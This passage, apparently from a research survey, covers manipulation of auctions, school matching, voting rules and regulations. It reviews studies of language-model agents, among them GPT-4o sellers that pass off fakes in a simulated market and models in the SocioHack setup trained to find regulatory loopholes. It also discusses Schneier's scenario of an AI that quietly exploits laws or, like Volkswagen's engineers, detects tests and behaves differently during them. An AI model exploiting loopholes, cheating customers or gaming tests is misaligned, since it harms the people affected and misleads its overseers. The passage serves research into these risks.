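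If both are honest, the bids are 10, 9 and 8. A wins both units and pays 8 for each, for a gain of 19 − 16 = 3. If A bids only for the first unit, the bids are 10 and 8. Both bids win, and the price is 0 because there is no losing bid. A now gains 10. The seller's revenue falls from 16 to 0, and one unit goes to B, who values it less than A does. This manipulation, which economists call demand reduction, is also a loophole because it defeats the auction's purpose.

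The proof for a single item relied on the fact that bidders cannot influence the price they pay. Here, A's bid for the second unit can set the price of the first. If that bid is b, A's gain is

```
b above 8:   two units at a price of 8,   gain = 19 − 16 = 3
b below 8:   one unit at a price of b,    gain = 10 − b
```

Lowering b from 9 to 7.5 therefore reduces A's gain from 3 to 2.5, and lying increases the gain only when b is below 7. A search that starts at the honest bid and makes small changes would find no improvement, while one that tries every whole-number bid would quickly find the exploit.

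A different payment rule removes the incentive by charging A for what the other bidders lose because A takes part. Without A, B would have won a unit worth 8 to B, so A pays 8 in total if it wins two units and nothing if it wins one. A gains 11 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding for only one unit.

The experiments with language-model bidders discussed next sell one item at a time, so they don't show whether a model would discover demand reduction.

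### One bidding script for every auction

Shading (bidding below one's value) is profitable in a first-price auction, but *Engineering Simplicity* shows that a low bid is weak evidence that a model has worked this out. In its auctions, three bidders compete for an item, and each bidder's value is drawn at random from $0 to $49. The main tests used four old models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding.

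GPT-4o usually planned to bid a little below its value to keep a profit margin. It did so in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. The table compares its average bid with the theoretically optimal bid, both as multiples of the bidder's value.

| Winner pays | Best bid | GPT-4o's average bid |
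|---|---|---|
| Own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Second-highest bid | 1 | 0.88 |
| Third-highest bid | 2 | 0.88 |

The best bid in the third-price auction is above the bidder's value. A bidder who raises their bid to b also wins when the higher rival bid is just under b. The bidder then pays the lower rival's bid, which averages half of b, so raising the bid increases the expected profit until b reaches twice the bidder's value.

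GPT-4o tended to bid slightly low under all three auction rules. This earned it some of the available profit in first-price auctions, but it lost items worth winning in second-price auctions and missed the profitable overbid entirely in third-price auctions. An experimenter who ran only first-price auctions might have concluded that GPT-4o had found the exploit. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to plan low bids under all three rules, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's plans were more mixed.

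All four models underbid on average in the second-price auction, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude to $5.30 for Gemma. When the prompt added Vickrey's point that a winner's own bid does not set the price, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think strategically about what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Misreporting cannot benefit a bidder in this auction, so a high rate of misreporting does not indicate skill at finding exploits.

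People also make mistakes in these auctions, but often different ones. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) compared five models with human bidders, whose behaviour they reconstructed from published summary statistics. In second-price auctions, humans mostly bid above their value, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small open model Llama-3-8B mostly bid below it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors were mostly overbids, although in *Engineering Simplicity* it underbid slightly on average.

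Humans and the three larger old models all strayed further from the theoretical bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. For them, choosing how far to bid below their true value was harder than bidding that value. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount in both, so it also lowered its first-price bids by about the profitable amount.

Shah and colleagues also tested last-minute bidding by GPT-4o in an eBay-style auction. If the auction closes at a fixed time, a last-minute bid leaves rivals no chance to respond. The bidders placed 63% of decisive bids in the last scheduled period under this rule, but only 7% when late bids extended the auction. Even an old model therefore used the tactic mainly where it offered an advantage. But GPT-4o may have recalled the tactic from training data, because it is well documented among human eBay users.

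Newer models rarely misreport their values in a second-price auction when given the standard description. *Engineering Simplicity* also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were within about 3 cents of their values on average. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that honest bidding is best.

However, rewording the payment rule could make some of them misreport. One version of the prompt described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, which is the same rule. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, most written for this version, it derived the formula that is correct for a first-price auction, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value against two rivals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

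### Four ways to match applicants to places

Matching mechanisms allocate places such as school seats or jobs without using prices. Applicants submit rankings, and each school has a priority order over the applicants. Suppose that schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and that the preferences and priorities are as follows:

- Ana prefers Y, then X, then Z.
- Ben and Cal both prefer X, then Y, then Z.
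- X gives priority to Ana, then Cal, then Ben.
- Y gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cal.

In deferred acceptance, everyone first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A school drops the applicant it is holding if one with higher priority applies. In this example, X holds Cal and rejects Ben. Ben then displaces Ana at Y, and Ana displaces Cal at X. Ana ends up at X, Ben at Y and Cal at Z. No applicant can gain by ranking schools out of their true order of preference, because a rejection from one school does not reduce the applicant's chances at the next. This guarantee doesn't extend to the schools or to groups of applicants who coordinate their lists.

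The Boston mechanism, which the city's public schools once used, follows the same steps but makes each acceptance final. In the first round, Y accepts Ana and X accepts Cal. Ben then finds Y already full and ends up at Z, his last choice. If he instead ranks Y first, his priority there beats Ana's and he gets his second choice, while Ana drops from her first choice to her last. Applicants can see fairly easily that they should not use their first rank on a school that will reject them.

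Top trading cycles lets applicants trade their priorities. Each applicant points to their favourite school, and each school points to its highest-priority applicant. Applicants in a closed loop get the school they point to, and the process repeats with those who remain. Ana points to Y, Y to Ben, Ben to X and X to Ana, so Ana and Ben both get their first choices. Cal gets Z, even though X gives Cal priority over Ben. This mechanism is also strategyproof for applicants.

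Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) reaches the same result in this example. Under deferred acceptance, Cal's provisional place at X caused Ben's rejection, but Cal later lost that place, so Cal's application to X hurt Ben and Ana without helping Cal. EADA removes X from Cal's list and runs deferred acceptance again, repeating this until no such applications remain.

EADA is not strategyproof, but its exploits are harder to spot. Suppose Ben's true order is X, Z, Y. If he reports it, Cal keeps X and Ben gets Z. If he instead reports X, Y, Z, he sets off the chain of rejections described above. EADA then cancels Cal's application to X, and Ben gets his first choice. To gain, he has to promote the school he likes least. The misreport's success also depends on Ana's list. If her second choice were Z instead of X, the chain would end before it reached Cal, and Ben would get Y, his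 last choice.

### Which misrankings paid

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested all four mechanisms in June 2026, along with random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose places in a random order. The applicants were GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models had replaced both by the end of 2026.

Each market had five applicants and five places, which the prompts described as jobs, high schools or nursery schools. The researchers used five sets of preferences and ran each combination 100 times, for 3,000 markets per mechanism. Every applicant saw all preferences and priorities and a step-by-step description of the rules, but not the mechanism's name or whether honesty was best. Full information makes manipulation as easy as possible, so these conditions favoured finding an exploit.

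The table shows how often applicants ranked truthfully. The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA cover the two sets of preferences that make EADA manipulable. The human figures come from earlier laboratory experiments, and the experiments on random serial dictatorship used different instructions.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Language models | Human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
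| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | about 70% |

The models misreported most under the Boston mechanism. In the markets that Hoshino and colleagues examined, applicants who misreported there often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, misreports often led to a worse place, even in the markets that could be manipulated. The experiment does not show whether the models misunderstood the rules or overthought them. Either explanation fits the difference between the two exploits, since Ben's trick under EADA requires him to predict a chain of rejections.

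The models also misreported their preferences under top trading cycles, where misreporting can't help an applicant. Gemini's truth-telling rates there mostly fell between 70% and 90%, generally lower than its rates under EADA, while GPT-5.2's were generally higher than its rates under EADA. Even when misreports don't help the applicant, they can make the result less efficient. A result is efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. For two sets of preferences, honest lists would have produced an efficient result under deferred acceptance, EADA and top trading cycles. In practice, EADA and top trading cycles did so less often than deferred acceptance.

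The 87% truth-telling rate under EADA is an ambiguous measure of the models' ability to find exploits, because in one of the manipulable markets only a specific applicant could gain by lying, and only if the others were honest. Even five perfect manipulators would mostly tell the truth there. The comparison with a fully honest market does not hold the other applicants' reports fixed, so some of the gains under Boston may have come from those applicants' mistakes. With five places, there are only 120 complete rankings, so a computer could find each applicant's best list against the reports the others actually submitted and count missed exploits directly.

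The exact instructions the applicants read under deferred acceptance are also uncertain, because the paper's appendix prints the EADA instructions under both headings. This is probably a copying error, since the models behaved differently under the two mechanisms.

Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither. They were therefore drawing partly on published theory, so their success may not carry over to a mechanism nobody has written about. Truth-telling was also about four percentage points lower when the prompt called the places jobs rather than schools, although the markets were identical.

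The four old models in *Engineering Simplicity* were similarly sensitive to wording under deferred acceptance. On average, they ranked 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%, while asking them what other students believed about their plans raised it to 9.1%.

### Sellers in a market with ratings

Sellers can also exploit the rating systems that online shops use to discourage cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds, using GPT-4o for every role. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers discover the quality only after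 paying, and then rate the seller.

The researchers interviewed the sellers each round about five ways to exploit the rating system. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest or more cautious one, and the answers did not enter the sellers' memory. The table shows how often the sellers chose the exploitative option.

| Exploit | Sellers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Switch to low quality in the final round | 100% |
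| Reset their identity to erase bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Sell low quality before buyers can see any history | 43.4% |
| Sacrifice profit to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

These rates measure willingness to use an exploit that someone else has pointed out. In the question about the final round, for example, sellers were told to imagine that their reputation was about to be deleted and asked whether they would switch to low quality. Another question was about cutting prices to gain a reputation, which was impossible in the market because the platform fixed all prices.

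Sellers cheated far less in the actual market. On average, about 46 of the 357 sales in a run were fakes, or 13%. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round, but from the second round onwards the ten sellers together made only 10 to 13 low-quality products per round, when their budgets would have allowed 90.

The sellers missed a much larger exploit. The buyers could afford everything on offer and bought all of it, so bad ratings did not reduce sales. Lei and colleagues prove that under these conditions the most profitable strategy is to cheat on every product in every round. A seller could earn $54 per round from nine fakes, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality products. Ten sellers who always cheated would have made $5,400 per run, but the actual sellers made about $1,234.

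The instructions partly explain this restraint. According to them, a better rating might attract more buyers and some products might go unsold, so honesty looked sensible. An agent searching for exploits could have discovered that ratings made no difference by cheating heavily for a few rounds and comparing the profits.

In another version of the market, sellers could warrant a product as high quality by staking $8 on the claim. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a fraction p of false claims, a warranted fake earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds one quarter. Fakes fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%.

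However, the warrants were optional, and buyers still bought everything. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller could therefore offer fakes without a warrant and keep the full $6. The warrant reduced cheating by GPT-4o, but a seller that searched more thoroughly could still exploit this loophole.

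## Voting rules

Applicants under deferred acceptance and bidders in a second-price auction are guaranteed to lose nothing by being honest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no reasonable voting rule gives voters the same guarantee when three or more candidates can win. Researchers therefore study how often manipulation helps a voter and how hard it is to find.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

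Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem for a rule that takes a ranking of all the candidates from each voter, accepts every possible ranking, and always names exactly one winner without using chance. If there are at least three candidates, the rule has at least one of these properties:

- It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favourite always wins, whatever the others report.
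- It is imposing: at least one candidate cannot win under any set of ballots.
- It is manipulable: in some election, some voter gets a winner they like better by reporting a false ranking.

Relaxing any of the conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible. With two candidates, majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator already gets their favourite and nobody else's ballot counts. A rule that collects rankings of A, B and C but always holds a majority vote between A and B is also strategyproof, although C can never win. Excluding candidates avoids the need for a dictator only if it leaves at most two possible winners.

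Changing the kind of ballot does not help either. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived the result from a broader theorem about games, which also covers systems where voters score candidates or list the ones they approve of. Unless such a system is trivial, some voter will have no ballot that is best regardless of what the others do.

A proof assistant (software that checks proofs step by step) cannot certify a reasonable deterministic voting rule as strategyproof for all preferences, because no such rule is. Auctions and school matching avoid the problem because their participants have a narrower range of preferences. A losing bidder is assumed not to care which rival wins, and an applicant cares only about their own place, but a voter may rank the candidates in any order.

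### Two ways round it, and what they cost

The first approach is to restrict which preferences voters can have. Suppose the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Under the median rule, each voter names their favourite, and the middle one wins.

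If five voters favour rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, the median is 30%, and that is the result. The voter who favours 20% would like a lower rate, but reporting 0% leaves the median at 30%, and reporting more than 30% raises it. An average would be manipulable because the same voter could lower the result from 30% to 26% by reporting 0%.

The guarantee fails for voters whose preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose three voters choose between a low, medium and high budget for a project. One wants a high budget but would rather have a low one than a medium one, because a half-funded project would waste the money. Of the other two, one favours low and the other medium. If all three vote honestly, the result is the medium budget, the first voter's last choice. If the first voter reports "low" instead, the result is the low budget, which that voter prefers. Conitzer and Walsh point out that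 rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked doesn't solve this, because it forces such voters to misreport their preferences.

The second way is to use chance, but the options are limited. A rule that uses chance is strategyproof if voting honestly gives each voter the highest expected utility, for any strengths of preference that fit the voter's ranking. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every such rule is a lottery over rules in which at most one voter's ballot matters and rules in which at most two candidates can win.

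One such rule draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. With 100 voters, a candidate whom 99 rank last still wins 1% of the time if the remaining voter ranks that candidate first. Another rule draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. If there are four candidates and every voter ranks the same two at the bottom, one of those two still wins one time in six, when the draw picks both.

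### A manipulation under the Borda rule

With three candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A supporter reports A > C > B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
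| All three A supporters report A > C > B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| The two B supporters also report C > B > A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

One supporter of A can change the winner from B to A by ranking B last instead of second. This is a manipulation, but whether it is a loophole depends on the rule's purpose. Three of the five voters ranked A first, so someone who believes in majority rule might say that the lie corrected a bad result, while someone who chose the Borda rule to find a broadly acceptable winner would disagree.

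As the last row shows, if all the A supporters lie, the B supporters can respond by promoting C, whom they prefer to A. C then wins, although all five voters prefer B to C.

### Can manipulation be too hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed choosing a voting rule under which finding a manipulation takes an impractical amount of computation. Manipulations would still exist, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows.

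But for many rules, they found a fast method. The manipulator puts their chosen candidate first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the chosen one. In the Borda example, the other four ballots give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. Putting A first raises A to 6. B would have 7 in second place, so C goes second and B goes last. With 20 candidates, this method needs at most 190 trial placements, although there are about 2.4 billion billion possible ballots.

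The method works when a candidate's score depends only on which candidates each voter ranks above and below that candidate. This is true of the Borda rule, plurality (the candidate with the most first places wins) and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats in pairwise majority votes. Second-order Copeland does not meet this condition because it adds up the Copeland scores of the rivals a candidate beats, and reordering candidates lower down the ballot can change those scores. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that manipulating this rule is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast in every case would also yield fast methods for many other problems for which none is known.

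Few elections use second-order Copeland, but in 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote. When there is only one winner, this method is called instant runoff. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices. A manipulator has to predict how a false ballot will change the order of eliminations, and each elimination affects the next.

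The hardness result applies only as the number of candidates grows without limit. With five candidates there are 120 possible ballots, and a computer can quickly try them all. Walsh (2010) pointed out in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* that NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so typical elections may be easy to manipulate even with many candidates.

Walsh tested how hard it is to find a strategic vote under instant runoff in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). The program searched for a ballot that would let one voter elect a chosen candidate, or proved that none existed. With 128 voters and 128 candidates ranked at random, this took about three minutes on average on an ordinary processor of the time. The best known upper bound for such a search was more than 10^26 steps. With the number of voters fixed, each extra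 candidate increased the work by about 0.8%. The search was also easy when votes were correlated, and when they were sampled from real votes by a faculty hiring committee or by scientists choosing a trajectory for a NASA spacecraft.

The hardest cases had many voters and many candidates, but a lone voter could hardly ever change the result in those cases. Other researchers have proved that manipulation is often easy on average under various assumptions about how people vote. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) surveys this work and concludes that hardness does not effectively prevent manipulation in many settings.

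Computational hardness offers little protection against a single manipulator who has a capable solver and knows the other ballots. An AI agent that can write and run a short program can try 120 ballots without any insight into voting. Hardness can also hinder the defender, because an auditor trying to certify that nobody could have manipulated a particular election faces the same search. A stronger obstacle to manipulation is that voters rarely know how everyone else will vote.

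### Learning to manipulate from a poll

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much of an obstacle this is. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast one strategic ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, where all the other voters voted honestly. These elections are about the size of a committee vote, where one ballot can plausibly decide the result.

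Each network received its voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- the number of first places each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each pairwise majority vote
- the margin of each pairwise vote
- the order of those margins by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone were honest

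During training, a program that could see every ballot marked which rankings were best for the voter, and the network learned to choose them from the limited information. With six candidates, the network had 720 rankings to choose from, including the voter's honest ranking.

The researchers measured the average gain from the network's ballot as a share of the most that could be at stake for the voter:

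```
gain = (utility with the network's ballot − utility with an honest ballot)
       / (utility of favourite − utility of least favourite)
```

A voter who values three candidates at 1, 0.6 and 0 gains 0.6 by changing the winner from the third to the second. An insincere ballot that produces a worse winner counts as a loss, so a network that often casts such ballots can score below zero. Holliday and colleagues compared these gains with those of an ideal manipulator, who sees every ballot and always picks the best response.

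The ideal manipulator gained under both the Borda rule and instant runoff. The networks did well against Borda, even when they knew only who won each pairwise vote, but gained much less against instant runoff. Learning to manipulate Borda also took smaller networks than some other rules did.

Much of the difference comes from how Borda scores are calculated. A candidate's score is the total number of times voters rank that candidate above a rival, so the pairwise margins determine the gaps between all the scores. A voter who knows the margins can work out exactly how any false ballot would change the result. Knowing only who wins each pairwise vote gives less precise information, but it still helps the voter identify strong rivals to rank lower.

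Instant runoff depends on details that such summaries leave out. Take nine voters:

- four rank A first
- two rank B > A > C
- three rank C > B > A

If all voters are honest, B is eliminated first with two votes, both ballots pass to A, and A beats C by 6 to 3. If one C supporter reports B > C > A, C is eliminated first instead. The two remaining C ballots pass to B, who beats A by 5 to 4, so the voter who lied gets their second choice rather than their last.

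If the two B supporters rank C second instead of A, the first-place counts stay the same, but C wins when everyone is honest. The same lie then makes B win instead of C, the liar's favourite. A voter can tell the two elections apart by knowing the honest winner, but not from first-place counts alone. In the experiments, networks given only the honest winner made 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff. With six candidates, first-place counts were not enough to profit reliably under any rule except plurality.

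NP-hardness was a poor predictor of whether the networks could manipulate a rule. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still learned to profit from manipulating it in two of the three types of simulated electorate. In the third, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit under Nanson's rule or under two others, Minimax and Split Cycle. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle resolves circular majorities by ignoring the narrowest win in each circle. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules across all the experiments.

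The networks' failures are weaker evidence than their successes because Holliday and colleagues did not calculate the best possible result with the same limited information. The gap between a network and the ideal manipulator therefore reflects both missing information and a lack of skill, and a better learner might close part of it. As the number of candidates rose, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain. The training method could not handle more than six candidates.

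Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, trained the voting rule as well. One network turned ballots into each candidate's chance of winning, while a second rewrote the ballots of about 20% of voters to serve those voters' interests. The researchers then froze the rule and trained new manipulators against it. When manipulators knew only their own preferences, or knew everyone's, the rule produced better results for the electorate than one trained on honest ballots alone. Manipulators who knew who would win an honest vote could still partly exploit it. Even where the new manipulators failed, their failure does not prove that the rule cannot be manipulated.

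### Certifying one election at a time

Strategyproofness concerns a single voter, but voters can also coordinate. A coalition can manipulate an election if its members, by changing their ballots together, can elect someone they all prefer to the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. No reasonable rule is immune to this in every election, but a simple check can sometimes prove that a particular election is immune.

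The check for instant runoff comes from *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025). It tests whether there is a "super Condorcet winner", a candidate who has more than an equal share of first places in every group of candidates they belong to. This means more than half against any single rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. With five candidates, there are 15 such groups to check for each candidate.

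Suppose C is such a candidate and a coalition wants to elect A instead. For A to win, C must be eliminated while A is still in the race. Every member of the coalition prefers A to C, so none of their honest ballots counts for C while A remains. Changing those ballots therefore cannot take votes from C, who keeps more than an equal share in every round and never comes last. The coalition fails regardless of its size or how well it plans its votes.

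How often this certificate is available depends on the electorate. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) studies very large electorates in which every ranking is equally likely. Under instant runoff, coalitions can manipulate 17% of such elections with three candidates, 50% with five and 96% with fourteen. Under Borda, they can manipulate essentially 100% with three or more candidates.

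Real preferences are less evenly balanced. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) tested standard rules on elections built from Netflix film ratings and on ballots from political elections. Under instant runoff, coalitions could manipulate fewer than 12% of the Netflix elections for every number of candidates from 3 to 11. Borda was among the most vulnerable rules.

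Durand explains the ordering with a model in which a fraction θ of voters share one ranking and the rest vote at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ. In a large electorate, coalitions can almost always manipulate the election below that threshold and almost never above it. With five candidates, the threshold is 0 for instant runoff, 1/7 for Minimax, 3/13 for plurality and 1/2 for Borda. A threshold of 0 means that even a slight common leaning is enough to protect instant runoff from manipulation in this model.

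Instant runoff therefore resists coalitions better than Minimax does, although Holliday and colleagues found Minimax harder for a lone voter to exploit. These rates assume that coalitions of any size can form and know all the ballots. Voters can seldom organise on that scale, but someone buying token-weighted votes on a blockchain can assemble a bloc. De Panafieu and colleagues interpret the rate mainly as a measure of how often honest voters would regret their ballots.

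### A test for language-model voters

The neural networks in these experiments learned from large numbers of examples. In the June 2026 benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, a language model gets only a written description of the election. The description gives the model's true ranking of the candidates, the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and the ballots of four other voters. A program scores the model's ballot against an exhaustive search.

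The benchmark has 600 elections with three, four or five candidates, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. Exactly half are manipulable. The model's prompt has four versions, with instructions to vote honestly, to get the best winner possible, to remember that honesty matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

In manipulable elections, the scoring records how often the model finds a profitable ballot, how often it finds the best one, and how often it misreports without gaining. In the others, it records how often the model misreports anyway. Invalid ballots count separately. The paper gives baselines for three simple policies:

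| Policy | Finds a profitable ballot | Finds the best ballot | Misreports when no lie can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 20.8% | 92.8% |
| Exhaustive search | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The success rate expected from chance depends on the voting rule. A random ballot is profitable 30% of the time in the manipulable instant-runoff elections but only 13% of the time in the manipulable Borda elections. A model that succeeded 30% of the time under both rules would therefore be doing no better than chance under instant-runoff, but would be showing some skill under Borda.

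The count of pointless misreports also needs careful interpretation. Under plurality, only first place affects the result, so a model that ranks its true favourite first and shuffles the other candidates is not voting strategically, but the benchmark still counts its ballot as a misreport.

The paper reports no results for language models. It describes a plan to run four models on all 600 elections with all four prompts, which would give 9,600 answers, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared which public projects models and human voters chose to fund, but did not test strategic misreporting.

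In the planned run, each model is asked only for a ballot and has at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) per answer. A low score would therefore show that a model cannot find the manipulation with little or no written reasoning.

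## Regulations and tax law

A program can't list every move open to someone subject to a law written in prose. A taxpayer can form a company, sign a contract, move abroad or do something that no legislator thought of. By comparison, a voter ranking five candidates has 120 possible ballots, and a program can work out the winner for each one. The taxpayer's payoff is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the authorities notice and on what a court decides.

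Judges can interpret a statute according to its purpose and reject a plan that complies with its wording. Ringe and Folkerts (2026) argue in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that courts neutralize most legal exploits through interpretation. Claiming that a statute has a loophole therefore partly involves predicting how a court would interpret it.

US tax practice has two standards for such predictions, which *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) calls "viable" and "correct". A viable plan has a reasonable basis in the legal texts, so a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. A correct plan would also survive in court. Many plans are viable but not correct, and their users hope to avoid an audit. Suppose such a plan saves $1 million, has a 10% chance of being audited, and would always fail an audit. If failure means only paying the tax owed,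 the plan is worth $900,000 on average, before interest and fees.

Rules written in prose can also have two readings with different payoffs. Suppose a low tax rate applies to people who are "over 65 and retired or disabled". A disabled 40-year-old qualifies if "over 65" applies only to the retired, but not if it applies to the disabled too. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests whether a model exploits this kind of ambiguity by swapping the tax rates and checking whether the model's reading changes. A model that always chooses the reading with the lower tax is exploiting the ambiguity rather than interpreting the rule.

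### Schneier's argument

Bruce Schneier has argued since 2021 that AI systems will exploit laws and regulations as they do software. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Someone might give an AI system the world's tax codes and ask for profitable loopholes, or a system with an ordinary goal might use a loophole without being asked to. Schneier considers the second more dangerous because people might never find out.

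Schneier argues that AI systems can find exploits by accident because nobody states a goal completely. A person sent to fetch coffee knows without being told not to snatch a cup from a stranger. Schneier's main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the tests might arrive at the same design, and its developers might see only the good results.

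Schneier's forecasts have become firmer over time. *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) said that the feasibility of new hacks depends heavily on the system being modelled. In a talk covered by *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier said that ambiguity in the rules offers some protection, and he expected financial systems to be among the first targets because they are lucrative and highly structured. By November 2026, he was describing the trend as under way. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* also reports the concern that legislatures take far longer to fix a law than software companies take to fix a program.

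The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI systems lack the context that people take for granted. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Volkswagen and can explain what was wrong with the scheme. Experiments can test the separate question of whether they act on that knowledge when the reward favors ignoring it.

Some evidence already exists on how well models find exploits when instructed to. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in real statutes, for example by narrowing a definition so that an important duty no longer applied. They then gave six models the original and altered versions and asked them to find the flaw. The best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

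In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts reported that language models had found previously unrecorded flaws in German regulations in force. The German constitution requires a regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and anything the cited provision does not cover is void. In July 2026, the government made the papers of an advisory council on occupational diseases confidential. It cited subsection 1 of the relevant statute, but Ringe and Folkerts argue that the power to make this rule comes from subsection 1a. If so, the rule is void, and someone could demand the papers.

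Courts would find it harder to resolve this kind of flaw through interpretation, because the citation requirement is itself a formality. The outcome is still uncertain, because subsection 1a refers to "the regulation under subsection 1", so the government could argue that its citation was sufficient. The examples were also selected, so they don't show how often the models' suggestions were wrong. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) describes the German work as an early stage of something that is definitely coming.

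### How SocioHack works

Liu and colleagues tested for accidental exploits with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory systems, or environments, in three groups:

- The 32 historical environments are real rules as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes, such as the US rule on share trading by company insiders. The amendments serve as the answer key.
- The 20 synthetic environments contain planted loopholes of ten general types. In one type, people gather just below a threshold, and in another, they improve a measured number without improving what it stands for. GPT-5.1 drafted the environments and human annotators refined them.
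- The 20 fictional environments move the synthetic ones to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, and keep the same rules, rewards and loopholes.

The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. It received the regulation, its role, the scoring rules and any patches made so far. Its task was to score well, with no instruction to find loopholes. It had no access to the list of actions that the simulator recognised, the rules for their effects, or the answer key.

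Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy wrote six plans in ordinary prose.
2. Another language model, Gemini-3-flash, acted as the simulator. It identified the recognised actions in each plan, worked out their effects and calculated a score.
3. The training algorithm converted the scores into rewards and updated the policy.
4. Gemini-3-flash wrote a patch for each successful exploit, and the patch joined the rules in the next prompt.

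The reward depended on the patches, on the best score so far and on how the six plans compared:

```
0         if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed
0.5 + q   if it is valid but does not beat the best earlier score
1 + q     if it is valid and beats the best earlier score
```

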